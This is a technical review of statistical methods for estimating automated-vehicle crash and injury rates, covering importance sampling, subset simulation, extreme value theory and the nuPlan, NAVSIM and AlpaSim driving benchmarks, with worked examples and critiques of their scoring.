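In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions and learns from a reward. A run without a crash received zero, and a run with a crash received a penalty that grew with its weight, so the network learned to produce crashes with small weights. Nearly all moments in traffic are uneventful and useless for training, so "dense" learning discards them. In a related task, where the network was trained simply to cause crashes, the researchers removed 99.3% of the time steps. When they kept all the steps, the network learned nothing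 useful.

In the paper's basic experiment, a simple model of an automated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway.

| | Natural traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million runs, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Number of crashes | about 37 | about 10,100 |
| Runs needed for an error of ±30% | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained traffic made crashes 20,000 times more frequent but made the test only 2,100 times faster, because the importance weights were uneven. The test needed about 290 crashes to reach the required precision with trained traffic, compared with about 30 with natural traffic. Both crash counts are calculated from the published rates.

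The weighted estimate agreed with the benchmark from natural traffic, which is evidence that the method works. This evidence is limited because the benchmark is based on 37 crashes and so has a standard error of about 16%.

Feng and colleagues also report that when they trained the network on runs it had generated itself, tests with the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by generating the training runs with a fixed policy. Both versions used weights that are unbiased in theory, so theoretical unbiasedness alone doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from a test of finite length.

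### One crash every 332 miles

The Autoware test used the criticality formula from 2021, so the 2023 figures don't measure how much time this test saved. The researchers simulated about 3,500 laps, which took around 936 hours on several cloud servers. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate. The paper's 2025 version already reported the same estimate from the same number of laps, so the tested software is from 2025 or earlier.

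Autoware had head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end crashes. Many happened because it applied right-of-way rules rigidly. On a roundabout, for example, it did not slow for a car that was clearly about to force its way in, and braked only once the car was in its path.

The laps also revealed faults unrelated to aggressive drivers. Autoware once stopped on a green light in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic lights. On a small roundabout, it sometimes tried to steer around a car that edged in, and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Liu and colleagues excluded laps on which Autoware got stuck from their crash-rate estimate.

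The comparison with human drivers is rough. The simulator counts every contact, including those with a speed difference below 5 mph, whereas crash records miss many minor bumps. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other vehicles instead of making it detect them, which probably made it look safer. Liu and colleagues list this shortcut and the realism of the simulated drivers as the main gaps between their simulation and reality. Neither problem is likely to explain a 1,000-fold difference.

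Autoware crashes too often to be a good test of the method, though. It crashes once every 332 miles, so plain Monte Carlo would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling is meant for much safer systems. One as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles to produce 100 crashes.

The group also ran both tests on the real Mcity track to show that this is feasible. A Tesla with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing the road, in five cases each, and passed all ten. A system that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. For the Driving Intelligence Test, a Lincoln running Autoware drove on the empty track among virtual vehicles, again without having to detect them. It crashed in several ways, as in the simulation. In one crash, a virtual car ran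 a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The Lincoln drove only a few laps, which is far too few to check the simulated crash rate.

### A failure in ordinary driving

Importance sampling can miss a fault that nobody foresaw. Suppose the invented system with a risk of one in a million has a second fault of this kind, which makes it crash in one ordinary run in a million, with no aggressive cut-in. Its true risk is then two in a million.

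Of the tester's 20,000 runs, 10,000 are ordinary, so the expected number of these crashes is 0.01. In 99 campaigns out of 100, the fault never appears. In those campaigns, the tester reports 1.0 crash per million runs with a standard error of 0.1. The true risk is 2.0 crashes per million runs, which is ten standard errors higher.

In the remaining campaign, the fault appears once. Ordinary runs have a weight of 2, because they make up half of the sample instead of nearly all of it. The crash therefore adds 2/20,000, or 100 per million, to the estimate. The tester reports about 101 per million, roughly fifty times the true rate. The average over the hundred campaigns is 2 per million, so the method is unbiased, but every campaign gives a wrong estimate.

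Half of the crashes in natural traffic now have a weight of 0.0002 and half have a weight of 2, so $\bar W$ is about 1, as in plain Monte Carlo. By the variance formula, the 20,000 runs therefore give an estimate no more precise than 20,000 plain ones would, and the true standard error is 10 per million, a hundred times what the tester reports. The tester can't see this because the reported error is calculated from the sampled runs, and none of them contains the fault. A small measured variance therefore doesn't prove coverage, meaning that the test has reached all the kinds of situation in which the system fails.

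The 10,000 ordinary runs do show, by the rule of three, that ordinary driving causes fewer than about 300 crashes per million runs. A complete report would give 1.0 ± 0.1 crashes per million runs for cut-ins and 0 to 300 for everything else. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester would need six million runs, twice as many as with plain Monte Carlo.

Automated systems may well have faults like this. Liu and colleagues warn that failures can happen in routine driving as well as in rare situations, but their criticality formula picks out moments that would be dangerous for a human driver. If a human would cope easily and the software would not, the simulator is unlikely to make that moment more frequent. The two low-risk roundabout cases, in which Autoware braked for no good reason, show that such faults exist. The competency test found those two, but it leaves out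 trivial cases, so a fault in the easiest driving would be found only if it happened to occur during the 3,500 laps.

This hardly matters for Autoware, because missed faults can only make the true crash rate higher than the estimate, and the system has clearly failed already. But if another system achieved a human-like crash rate in the same test, the estimate could be far too low without any sign of a problem in the data.

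### Unbiased relative to the traffic model

Even a test that misses nothing estimates only the crash rate in the simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues define their estimates as unbiased because they have "the same mathematical expectations" as those from natural traffic in the simulator. They add that the results can represent safety on real roads because the simulated traffic comes entirely from recorded driving. This assumes that the traffic model matches real traffic, and the weights can't correct for any mismatch.

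If aggressive cut-ins happen in two runs out of 10,000 instead of one, the weight in the example should be 0.0004, and the estimate is half what it should be. If the model gives a maneuver a probability of zero, sampling will never produce it. Probabilities for rare behavior are also the hardest to estimate from recordings, as TNO's two density curves showed.

Different traffic models can produce the same human crash rate, so matching that rate doesn't show that a model will measure an automated car's safety correctly. Suppose a model contains twice as many lapses as real traffic, but they are milder, so each is half as likely to end in a crash between human drivers. The model's human crash rate would be correct, but an automated car that handles mild lapses well and severe ones badly would look safer than it is.

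In the Michigan model, drivers cause crashes by failing to notice something. The federal study of crash causes that Liu and colleagues cite attributes about 41% of crashes to such failures and 33% to bad decisions. The model is calibrated so that these lapses are frequent enough to account for both kinds of crash. But a driver who sees the automated car and pushes in anyway may behave differently from one who hasn't seen it, for example by backing off at the last moment.

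Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, object that crash-rate estimates depend on complete and accurate recordings of how people drive, which are expensive and difficult to collect. They propose measuring what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous for a system, regardless of how often each occurs. They argue that for highly automated vehicles this ranks systems in about the same order as crash rates would. It may be a good way to compare two systems, but it can't show whether either is safer than a human driver, because that depends on how often the dangerous scenarios occur.

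### The researchers' safeguards

One of the Michigan group's defences against bad weights is to give natural behavior a share α of the mixture. Anything the traffic model allows can then still occur in the simulator, and no single moment can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. This also limits the damage if the human stand-in is a poor guide to the system's weaknesses. A short test can still miss those weaknesses, as in the invented example, where half of the runs were ordinary and still missed the fault.

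Fewer than 10% of real collisions happen at roundabouts. Liu and colleagues set separate limits for intersections and other places to get a range of crash types. They say that treating all places alike would produce an unbalanced mix of crashes and require longer tests.

The most convincing safeguard is the 2023 paper's comparison with natural traffic, which covered the types of crash, the speeds at impact and the near misses as well as the overall crash rate. Feng and colleagues also tested a second vehicle model in the same trained traffic, without retraining the traffic, and again got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster. Natural traffic doesn't depend on a guess about where crashes occur, so the comparison could reveal a fault in ordinary driving that the weighted runs had missed. The comparison took 234 million short runs with a simple vehicle model, about 67,000 times the number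 of laps that Autoware drove.

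## Estimating injury probability by subset simulation

Subset simulation uses the near misses from one stage of testing to find worse ones in the next, so it doesn't need an advance guess about which situations cause crashes, as importance sampling does. Engineers first developed it to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in an earthquake. In the 2025 conference paper *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues used it to estimate the probabilities of two levels of injury at once.

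### Cut-ins in front of a short-sighted car

The researchers fitted a statistical model to 12,443 recorded cut-ins. It describes each cut-in with 15 numbers: 12 for the other vehicle's path, one for the duration, and two for the car's own starting speed and sideways position. The model is a mixture of bell-shaped components, six for each side of the car. The researchers drew cut-ins only from the component that produced the most collisions, about ten times as many as the next, so their results apply only to that kind of cut-in.

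The system under test is adaptive cruise control with emergency braking of up to 10 m/s². It detects other vehicles perfectly within 30 metres and treats the road beyond as empty, as a car with a perception fault might. The limited range also made the experiment possible, because without it the system failed so rarely that checking the result by plain Monte Carlo would have taken billions of runs.

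Subset simulation needs a measure of danger to rank the runs. The researchers started from the brake threat number (BTN), which is the share of the available braking that the car needs to avoid a collision. In the 10-metre cut-in from the start of this report, the car needs about 3.5 m/s², so with 10 m/s² available the BTN is 0.35. At 1, braking can only just prevent a crash. For runs that end in a crash, the researchers added the speed difference at impact, Δv, in metres per second:

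$$S = \min(BTN, 1) + \Delta v$$

A near miss therefore scores between 0 and 1, and a crash at 15 m/s scores 16. The search continues until enough runs crash at 26.2 m/s (94 km/h) or more. At that speed, the injury risk function gives a 40% probability of a critical injury.

### How the search works

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, sets out the standard procedure. Applied to cut-ins, with 1,000 runs per stage, it goes as follows:

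1. Draw 1,000 cut-ins at random from the statistical model, simulate them and rank them by danger.
2. Keep the 100 most dangerous. The score that separates them from the rest becomes the first threshold, which a random cut-in exceeds with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Use each of the 100 to start a Markov chain, a sequence in which each run depends only on the one before. To get the next run, change each parameter slightly. Accept a more probable value always, and a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. Then simulate the result. If it falls below the threshold, discard it and count the previous run again.
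4. After nine steps in each chain there are 1,000 runs above the threshold. Rank them, keep the top 100, and set a higher threshold.
5. Repeat until at least a tenth of the runs in a stage are failures.

The third step keeps the runs in their natural proportions, except that all of them are above the threshold. The share that passes the next threshold therefore estimates a conditional probability. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the events of passing each threshold and F is failure, then

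$$P(F) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F \mid F_L)$$

Multiplying six factors of 0.1 gives a probability of one in a million. Each factor comes from 1,000 runs, so its relative variance is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, if the runs are independent. The six variances add up to 0.054, and the square root of that is a relative error of 23%. Since each stage after the first reuses 100 runs, the estimate takes 5,500 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million for the same precision.

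In a test problem with a known answer of one in ten billion, Zuev obtained 1.58 in ten billion from 9,100 runs.

In practice, the runs are not independent, because each is a slightly altered copy of the one before. If a chain of ten runs contains only as much information as three independent ones, the variance of each of the five later factors is 0.03, and the relative error of the whole estimate grows from 23% to 40%. Very small changes to the parameters produce near-copies, while large changes often produce runs below the threshold, in which case the chain repeats the previous run. Zuev recommends a step size at which the chain accepts 30% to 50% of the new runs. The stages are also somewhat dependent, since the runs in a late stage may all descend from a few early ones.

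The errors are also lopsided. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) repeated one estimate 500 times and found that the results were far from normally distributed, although their logarithms were close to normal. An analyst should therefore state the uncertainty as a factor, such as "within a factor of two", rather than as a plus or minus.

### Two thousand times fewer runs

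Even a mild crash has some chance of causing a serious injury, so Gyllenhammar and colleagues had to use the runs from every stage. For each stage, they averaged the injury probability of the runs that were not carried forward to the next stage, and weighted that average by how common such runs are. If each stage carries forward a tenth of its runs, the weights are 90%, 9%, 0.9% and so on. They repeated the procedure 36 times and compared the results with 193 million plain Monte Carlo runs.

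| Injuries per million cut-ins | Subset simulation, average | Standard deviation between repetitions | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 21 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Critical or worse | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Simulated runs | about 96,000 each | | 193 million |

Subset simulation used 2,000 times fewer runs, but its estimates are three to four times too high. Chance can't explain the gap, because the standard error of the plain estimates is at most 3% for serious injuries and 10% for critical ones.

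Very severe crashes that subset simulation reached and plain sampling missed can't be the main reason for the gap either, although the researchers suggest this explanation. None of the 193 million plain runs reached the stopping speed, so by the rule of three, such crashes happen in fewer than about 0.016 cut-ins per million. Even if all of them caused critical injuries, they would account for only 1% of the gap. The weights might explain part of the gap. The printed formula assumes that every stage passes on 10% of its runs, but the first passed on 5%, because only about 6% of the initial runs had a meaningful BTN. If the researchers used the formula as printed, it would roughly double the estimates.

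The saving also looks smaller when the two methods are compared at the same spread. The 36 estimates vary by 12% to 13%, and plain sampling could match that with at most 11 million runs for serious injuries and 116 million for critical ones. The saving is then at most about 110-fold and 1,200-fold, respectively. Estimates with a small spread can also be inaccurate. With only 96,000 runs, plain sampling would typically miss the true rate of serious injuries by 125% or less, whereas subset simulation overestimated it by about 220%.

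An overestimate at least does not make the system look safer than it is. The researchers also propose using the method to compare versions of a system. That works if the bias is about the same for each version, but they did not test whether it is.

The severe crashes also revealed a flaw in the traffic model. It did not require the other vehicle to start in the next lane, and in some of the worst runs that vehicle started almost directly ahead of the car, so those runs were not cut-ins. Any method that concentrates on the tail of a fitted density will find such errors, and will count them as risk unless someone inspects the runs.

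### Where the search goes wrong

The search can fail if danger doesn't increase steadily on the way to a crash. In an example from Breitung, a system depends on two independent standard normal variables, x and y. It fails if x exceeds 4, which has a probability of 32 in a million, or if y exceeds 5, which has a probability of 0.29 in a million. The danger measure rises slowly with x until 3.5 and then steeply, but it rises steeply with y at first and then slowly. The early stages therefore keep runs with a high y and drop most of those with a high x, although x causes almost all the failures. If the search finds only the failures from y, the estimate is about 110 times too low.

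*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports running the standard method 100 times on a function of this kind. The estimates fell into two clusters because the search sometimes missed the main failure region. A tester who ran the method once and got an estimate in the low cluster would see no sign of the error. This problem would not arise for the same system if danger rose in proportion to x and y.

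Measures of danger in driving have similar gaps. For example, a measure based on braking does not detect the danger from a vehicle that is still in its own lane, even if it is about to swerve sharply.

Separate failure regions are a related problem, since small steps rarely take a chain from one to another. Breitung ran the search 50 times on a function with four equally likely failure regions. It found all four regions in nine runs, three in 29, two in 11 and one in the remaining run. He warns that missing regions could lead to underestimates. This need not happen in his symmetrical example, because the conditional probabilities are the same in every region. But if the regions differ, as in the example with x and y, missing one can leave most of the risk out of the estimate. In the cut-in study, the most severe runs formed three distinct groups.

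A third difficulty is software that behaves differently in identical runs, as Waymo's does. Suppose a camera randomly fails to detect the vehicle ahead once in 10,000 runs. The search keeps such a run because it was dangerous, changes the gap by a few centimetres and simulates the scenario again. This time the camera works, so the new run isn't dangerous. The chain then mostly repeats its starting point, so ten runs provide little more information than one. If the simulator lets testers set the random numbers that cause the fault, they can treat those numbers as extra parameters and change them gradually too.

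Another solution is splitting, which branches a run partway through. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, tested a simulated car changing lanes on a motorway, with random sensor errors modelled on those of a real lidar detector. They started with 250 runs and repeatedly discarded the 25 safest. To replace each one, they copied a surviving run up to the moment it crossed the current danger threshold, then simulated the rest of the run with new sensor errors.

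For three of the four traffic rules tested, the estimated probability of a violation was within about a third of the value from 100,000 plain simulation runs. For the rule broken least often, the estimate was seven times the value from the plain runs, but those runs included only about five violations. With some settings, all the surviving runs had the same danger score, so the method could not choose between them.

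### Learned versions of the search

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard thresholds with a gradual weighting that favors dangerous runs more strongly at each stage. The method also uses the slope of the danger measure to move each chain toward danger rather than at random. A neural network reshapes the distributions from neighboring stages so that they overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to estimate.

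They compared it with plain sampling and with multilevel splitting, which, like subset simulation, uses hard thresholds. All three had the same simulation budget. The table shows the typical relative error, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

| Test problem | Failure probability, per million | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in wind | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
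| Toy car climbing a hill | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing game, driver A | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, driver B | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill problem, where the failure region has a very irregular shape. The two racing drivers are neural networks with almost the same average score, 903 and 899, yet A fails more than twice as often as B. The errors for the racing game include only random spread, not bias, because even two million plain runs did not establish the true rates precisely.

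The racing simulator couldn't supply slopes, so the researchers estimated them with a second model. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) argue in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that such Markov chain methods generally work only with few parameters, unless testers have expert knowledge or a system that provides slopes. They use the chain only to train a neural network. At each moment of a run, the network takes the current situation as input and outputs a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's acceleration. Importance weights then correct the estimate.

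In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, their estimates from 50,000 runs were off by 9% on average, compared with 28% for plain sampling. On a balancing problem with two ways to fail, their method found both, while an older learning method found only one and reported about half the true probability. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes how other researchers returned to the idea of stages, training normalizing flows on a series of increasingly rare events much like those in subset simulation.

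### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory uses near misses without searching for crashes at all. An analyst records how dangerous each encounter was, fits a curve to the most dangerous ones, and extends it to the point where a crash happens. This also works with data from real roads, where nobody can re-run a near miss with a smaller gap. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral thesis, recommends fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to all values above a threshold u, which gives

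$$P(X > x) = \zeta_u \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here ζ_u is the share of values above the threshold, σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail.

In a hypothetical example, a fleet exceeds a BTN of 0.5 a thousand times in a million kilometres, σ is 0.05, and a crash happens at a BTN of 1. If ξ is 0, the curve is exponential and predicts one crash every 22 million kilometres. If ξ is 0.1, it predicts one every million kilometres, and if ξ is −0.1, it predicts no crashes. The analyst has to estimate ξ from the near misses, so small errors in the fit can greatly change the predicted crash rate.

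The choice of danger measure matters just as much. Åsljung compared measures of how close a collision is, such as time to collision, with measures of how close the car is to the point where it can no longer avoid one, such as the BTN. Only the second kind gave credible crash rates. One reason may be that the same time to collision can require very different levels of braking. At 1.2 seconds, a car closing at 30 km/h needs to brake at 3.5 m/s², while one closing at 90 km/h needs more than 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage.

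Åsljung checked the BTN estimates against crash statistics, using 250,000 km driven by people. The estimated crash rate depended on the threshold. When the threshold admitted only the most extreme events, the drivers appeared much safer than average, which Åsljung considers plausible because they were trained test drivers. But nobody knows those drivers' true crash rate, so the check could only reveal large errors.

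For subset simulation, the choice of measure made less difference, and all the measures Åsljung tried gave estimates fairly close to the true failure rate. The method uses only the order of the runs, so it doesn't matter whether a near miss scores 0.8 or 0.9 as long as it ranks above the milder ones. The definition of failure still matters, because a BTN based on predictions of the other vehicle's movements gave four times as many failures as one calculated afterward from the vehicles' actual movements.

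Neither method works well for crashes without milder precursors. A car may brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there even if no earlier encounter looked dangerous. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses such false braking as its main example. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, and manufacturers have traditionally measured it by driving long distances on real roads.

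The researchers reviewed methods for reducing that distance. For each method, they asked whether its effect can be quantified, what threatens its validity, which steps in its argument are missing, and whether it works without access to the software's internals. They found substantial shortcomings in every method and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. For level 3 systems, whose full test distance would be impractical, the draft technical specification ISO/TS 5083 suggests about as much test driving as for current level 2 systems, in which a human driver still supervises the car.

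## The nuPlan and NAVSIM driving scores

The methods described so far estimate how often a system crashes or injures somebody. Researchers who build driving software often ask the simpler question of whether theirs drives better than other people's. To answer it, they use public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scenes with a fixed rule for scoring each result. nuPlan and NAVSIM are two widely used benchmarks.

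### What nuPlan tests

The self-driving company Motional released nuPlan with 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test is a 15-second scene from those recordings. nuPlan tests only the planner, the part of the software that decides where the car should go. The planner receives a detailed map and the exact position, direction and speed of nearby road users, so perception errors can't occur.

*NuPlan* (2021) describes three tasks. In the open-loop task, the planner repeatedly proposes a path, and nuPlan compares it with the human driver's path over the next 8 seconds. The score falls as the two paths diverge in position or heading. The car keeps following the recording whatever the planner proposes.

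In nuPlan's two closed-loop tasks, the simulated car follows the planner's proposed path for a moment, and the planner then has to continue from wherever the car ends up. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements in one task and react to the car in the other. nuPlan scores each scene with a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and compliance with the speed limit. It multiplies this average by penalties for collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. Most of these penalties reduce the scene's score to zero.

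### Good predictions, bad driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran a range of planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes. All scores are out of 100.

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
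| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for following another vehicle that was already more than twenty years old. The car keeps to the centre of its lane, and its acceleration is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

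where v is its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the safety margin. The constants a and δ set how strongly it accelerates. IDM drove better than every purely learned planner in the study and predicted the human's path worst. In one scene, for example, it chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, which gave it a high closed-loop score and a low open-loop one.

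PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives the route's centreline and the car's own recent motion, but no information about other vehicles. It still had the best open-loop score of any planner. When it drove the car in the same scene, its small errors built up until the car left the road.

PDM-Hybrid drives exactly like PDM-Closed, but its open-loop score is twice as high, at 84 instead of 42. PDM-Closed simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best by a rule much like nuPlan's closed-loop score. PDM-Hybrid adds a neural network that adjusts only the part of the path more than 2 seconds ahead, a part that nuPlan's controller never uses. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged the three scores.

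These results are too old to rank today's planners, but they show that a planner can score well at imitating human driving and still drive badly.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

Replayed cars can't brake for the simulated one, so they cause false collisions. If the human drove at 50 km/h with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed, and the planner chooses 40 km/h, the replayed car hits the simulated one after about 7 seconds. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which this lack of reaction accounted for the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

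nuPlan and NAVSIM deal with this by not blaming the car when somebody hits it from behind. That removes many false failures, but it also excuses a system that brakes hard for no reason.

In nuPlan's reactive task, the other vehicles follow the IDM formula. They brake for the car but never leave the centre of their lane, and Dauner and colleagues call them unrealistically passive. In the last row of the table, the same human path scores 94 when the traffic replays the recording and 80 when it reacts. The human was responding to the recorded vehicles, which move differently in the reactive task.

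*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) adds that IDM may have an unfair advantage as a planner when the traffic around it uses a similar formula. This can't have mattered much in the 2023 results, since IDM scored 77 in reactive traffic and 76 in replayed traffic. Traffic models fitted to recorded human driving, like the Michigan group's, could be more realistic than either kind of traffic.

### NAVSIM's composite score

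nuPlan can't test software that drives from camera images, because there are no images of what the cameras would have seen if the car had moved differently. *NAVSIM* (2024) gets around this by asking for only one plan per scene. The system receives images from eight cameras, lidar data, its own speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. It can also use the previous 1.5 seconds. It then plans a path for the next 4 seconds and gets no chance to revise it. NAVSIM moves a simulated car along the path while the other road users replay the recording.

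NAVSIM uses 120 hours of nuPlan's recordings. It simulates the result of a system's plan, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, classifies it as open-loop evaluation because the system never has to deal with the consequences of its plan.

The score for a scene, called the PDM score, is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian and is to blame, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
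- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely have covered, up to 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would at any moment hit something within a set time by keeping its speed and direction, and otherwise 1.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits and otherwise 0.

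NAVSIM averages the scores over all scenes and reports them out of 100. Human drivers score 94.8. They lose almost all of the other 5.2 points on progress, where they score 87.5, because NAVSIM measures progress relative to a planner that drives faster than they do. A system can therefore outscore humans on progress by driving faster.

The test scenes are also harder than normal driving. The researchers removed scenes in which a car that kept its speed and direction would score above 80, and scenes in which the human scored below 80, which often had labelling errors. This cut that car's score from 79 to 22. The remaining 12,000 or so test scenes distinguish well between systems, but the mix of scenes no longer matches what drivers normally meet.

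### How the average hides a crash

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the formula. The cautious one never crashes, while the fast one makes more progress but comes close to a collision in a tenth of the scenes and hits another vehicle in one scene in 1,000.

| | Cautious system | Fast system |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (weight 5) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Time to collision (weight 5) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Comfort (weight 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
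| Score before collisions | 91.7 | 93.8 |
| Scenes with a collision | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Final score | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Final score if time to collision had weight 10 | 94.1 | 92.6 |

The fast system scores higher, even though it collides in one of every 1,000 four-second scenes, or once every 67 minutes. These collisions lower its score by less than a tenth of a point, because a collision multiplies the score by zero only for the scene in which it happens. The fast system would stay ahead until it crashed in one scene in 45, or once every three minutes.

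The ranking also depends on the weights, since doubling the weight of time to collision puts the cautious system first. Nothing in the data determines which weights are right. NAVSIM's developers took their weights from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge, and report that equal weights would not have changed the top three places in their 2024 competition.

A real system can also rank higher overall despite a worse collision score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists published collision scores of 99.5 for SafeDrive and 98.5 for SparseDriveV2. SparseDriveV2 loses three times as many points for collisions, but it makes more progress and has a higher overall score, 92.0 against 91.6.

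### Pseudo-simulation in NAVSIM's second version

A plan that looks good for 4 seconds may leave the car in a position it can't recover from. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with a second stage, which became the basis of NAVSIM v2.

Before any system takes the test, the researchers build a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene. They use it to produce camera images from positions around the point that the human reached after 4 seconds. The positions are up to 2 metres to either side, and further forward or back. In the first stage, the system plans from the real images and gets a score s₁. In the second, it plans another 4 seconds from each set of artificial images. The final score is

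$$s = s_1 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-d_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here s₂,ᵢ is the score from position i, and dᵢ is the distance from that position to the end point of the system's first plan. With σ² at 0.1 and distances in metres, a position half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at the end point, and a position 1 metre away counts less than 1% as much. If the system drifts to the left, the scores from positions on that side therefore get almost all the weight.

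The score for each stage also adds driving against traffic and running a red light to the multiplying penalties, and lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average. The other vehicles now react, using IDM. If the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, the system isn't penalised for breaking it. This avoids penalising sensible moves, such as using the opposite lane to pass a parked van, but can also leave bad driving unpenalised.

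To check the method, Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through both pseudo-simulation and nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, so one accounts for about 80% of the variation in the other. Single-stage scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop scores and accounted for about 70% of their variation. Pseudo-simulation needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an 8-second closed-loop run.

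That improvement is real but modest. The correlation supports the two-stage scoring but not the artificial images, because the 83 planners received exact positions instead of images. A separate test of the images used one camera-based system. Its first-stage planning score was 62.3 with real images and 61.0 with artificial ones, although it recognised roads and vehicles noticeably less well in the artificial images.

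The new test is much harder. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led the test's leaderboard with a score of 56.6, again using exact positions. The best camera-based system, DrivoR, scored 54.5.

Wang and colleagues compared the original NAVSIM score with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the computer-rendered CARLA simulator. For eight systems with published results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, but with so few systems, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. NAVSIM's progress score correlated much more strongly with the Bench2Drive result (0.83) than its collision score did (0.45), partly because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth on Bench2Drive.

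### The closed-loop benchmarks of 2026

Newer benchmarks let camera-based software drive through reconstructed streets, with images generated as the car moves. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) describes a 2026 competition that uses the company's AlpaSim simulator. One track uses nuPlan data, and the other, called PAI, uses scenes from nine countries in Europe, Asia and North America. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80% of the distance the human driver covered.

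In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same software on AlpaSim, NAVSIM and two other benchmarks with reconstructed streets, HUGSIM and Odyssey. All scores here are out of 100.

| Software | NAVSIM | AlpaSim (PAI) | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 33.1 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 77.4 | 45.7 | 55.2 |
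| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 90.7 | 46.0 | 49.4 |

DrivoR ranks first on NAVSIM, just over a point below the human score, but fails half of the AlpaSim scenes. The AlpaSim comparison isn't entirely fair, because the last two systems had trained in AlpaSim and the others had never seen its images. However, none of the five had trained in HUGSIM, and DrivoR doesn't lead there either.

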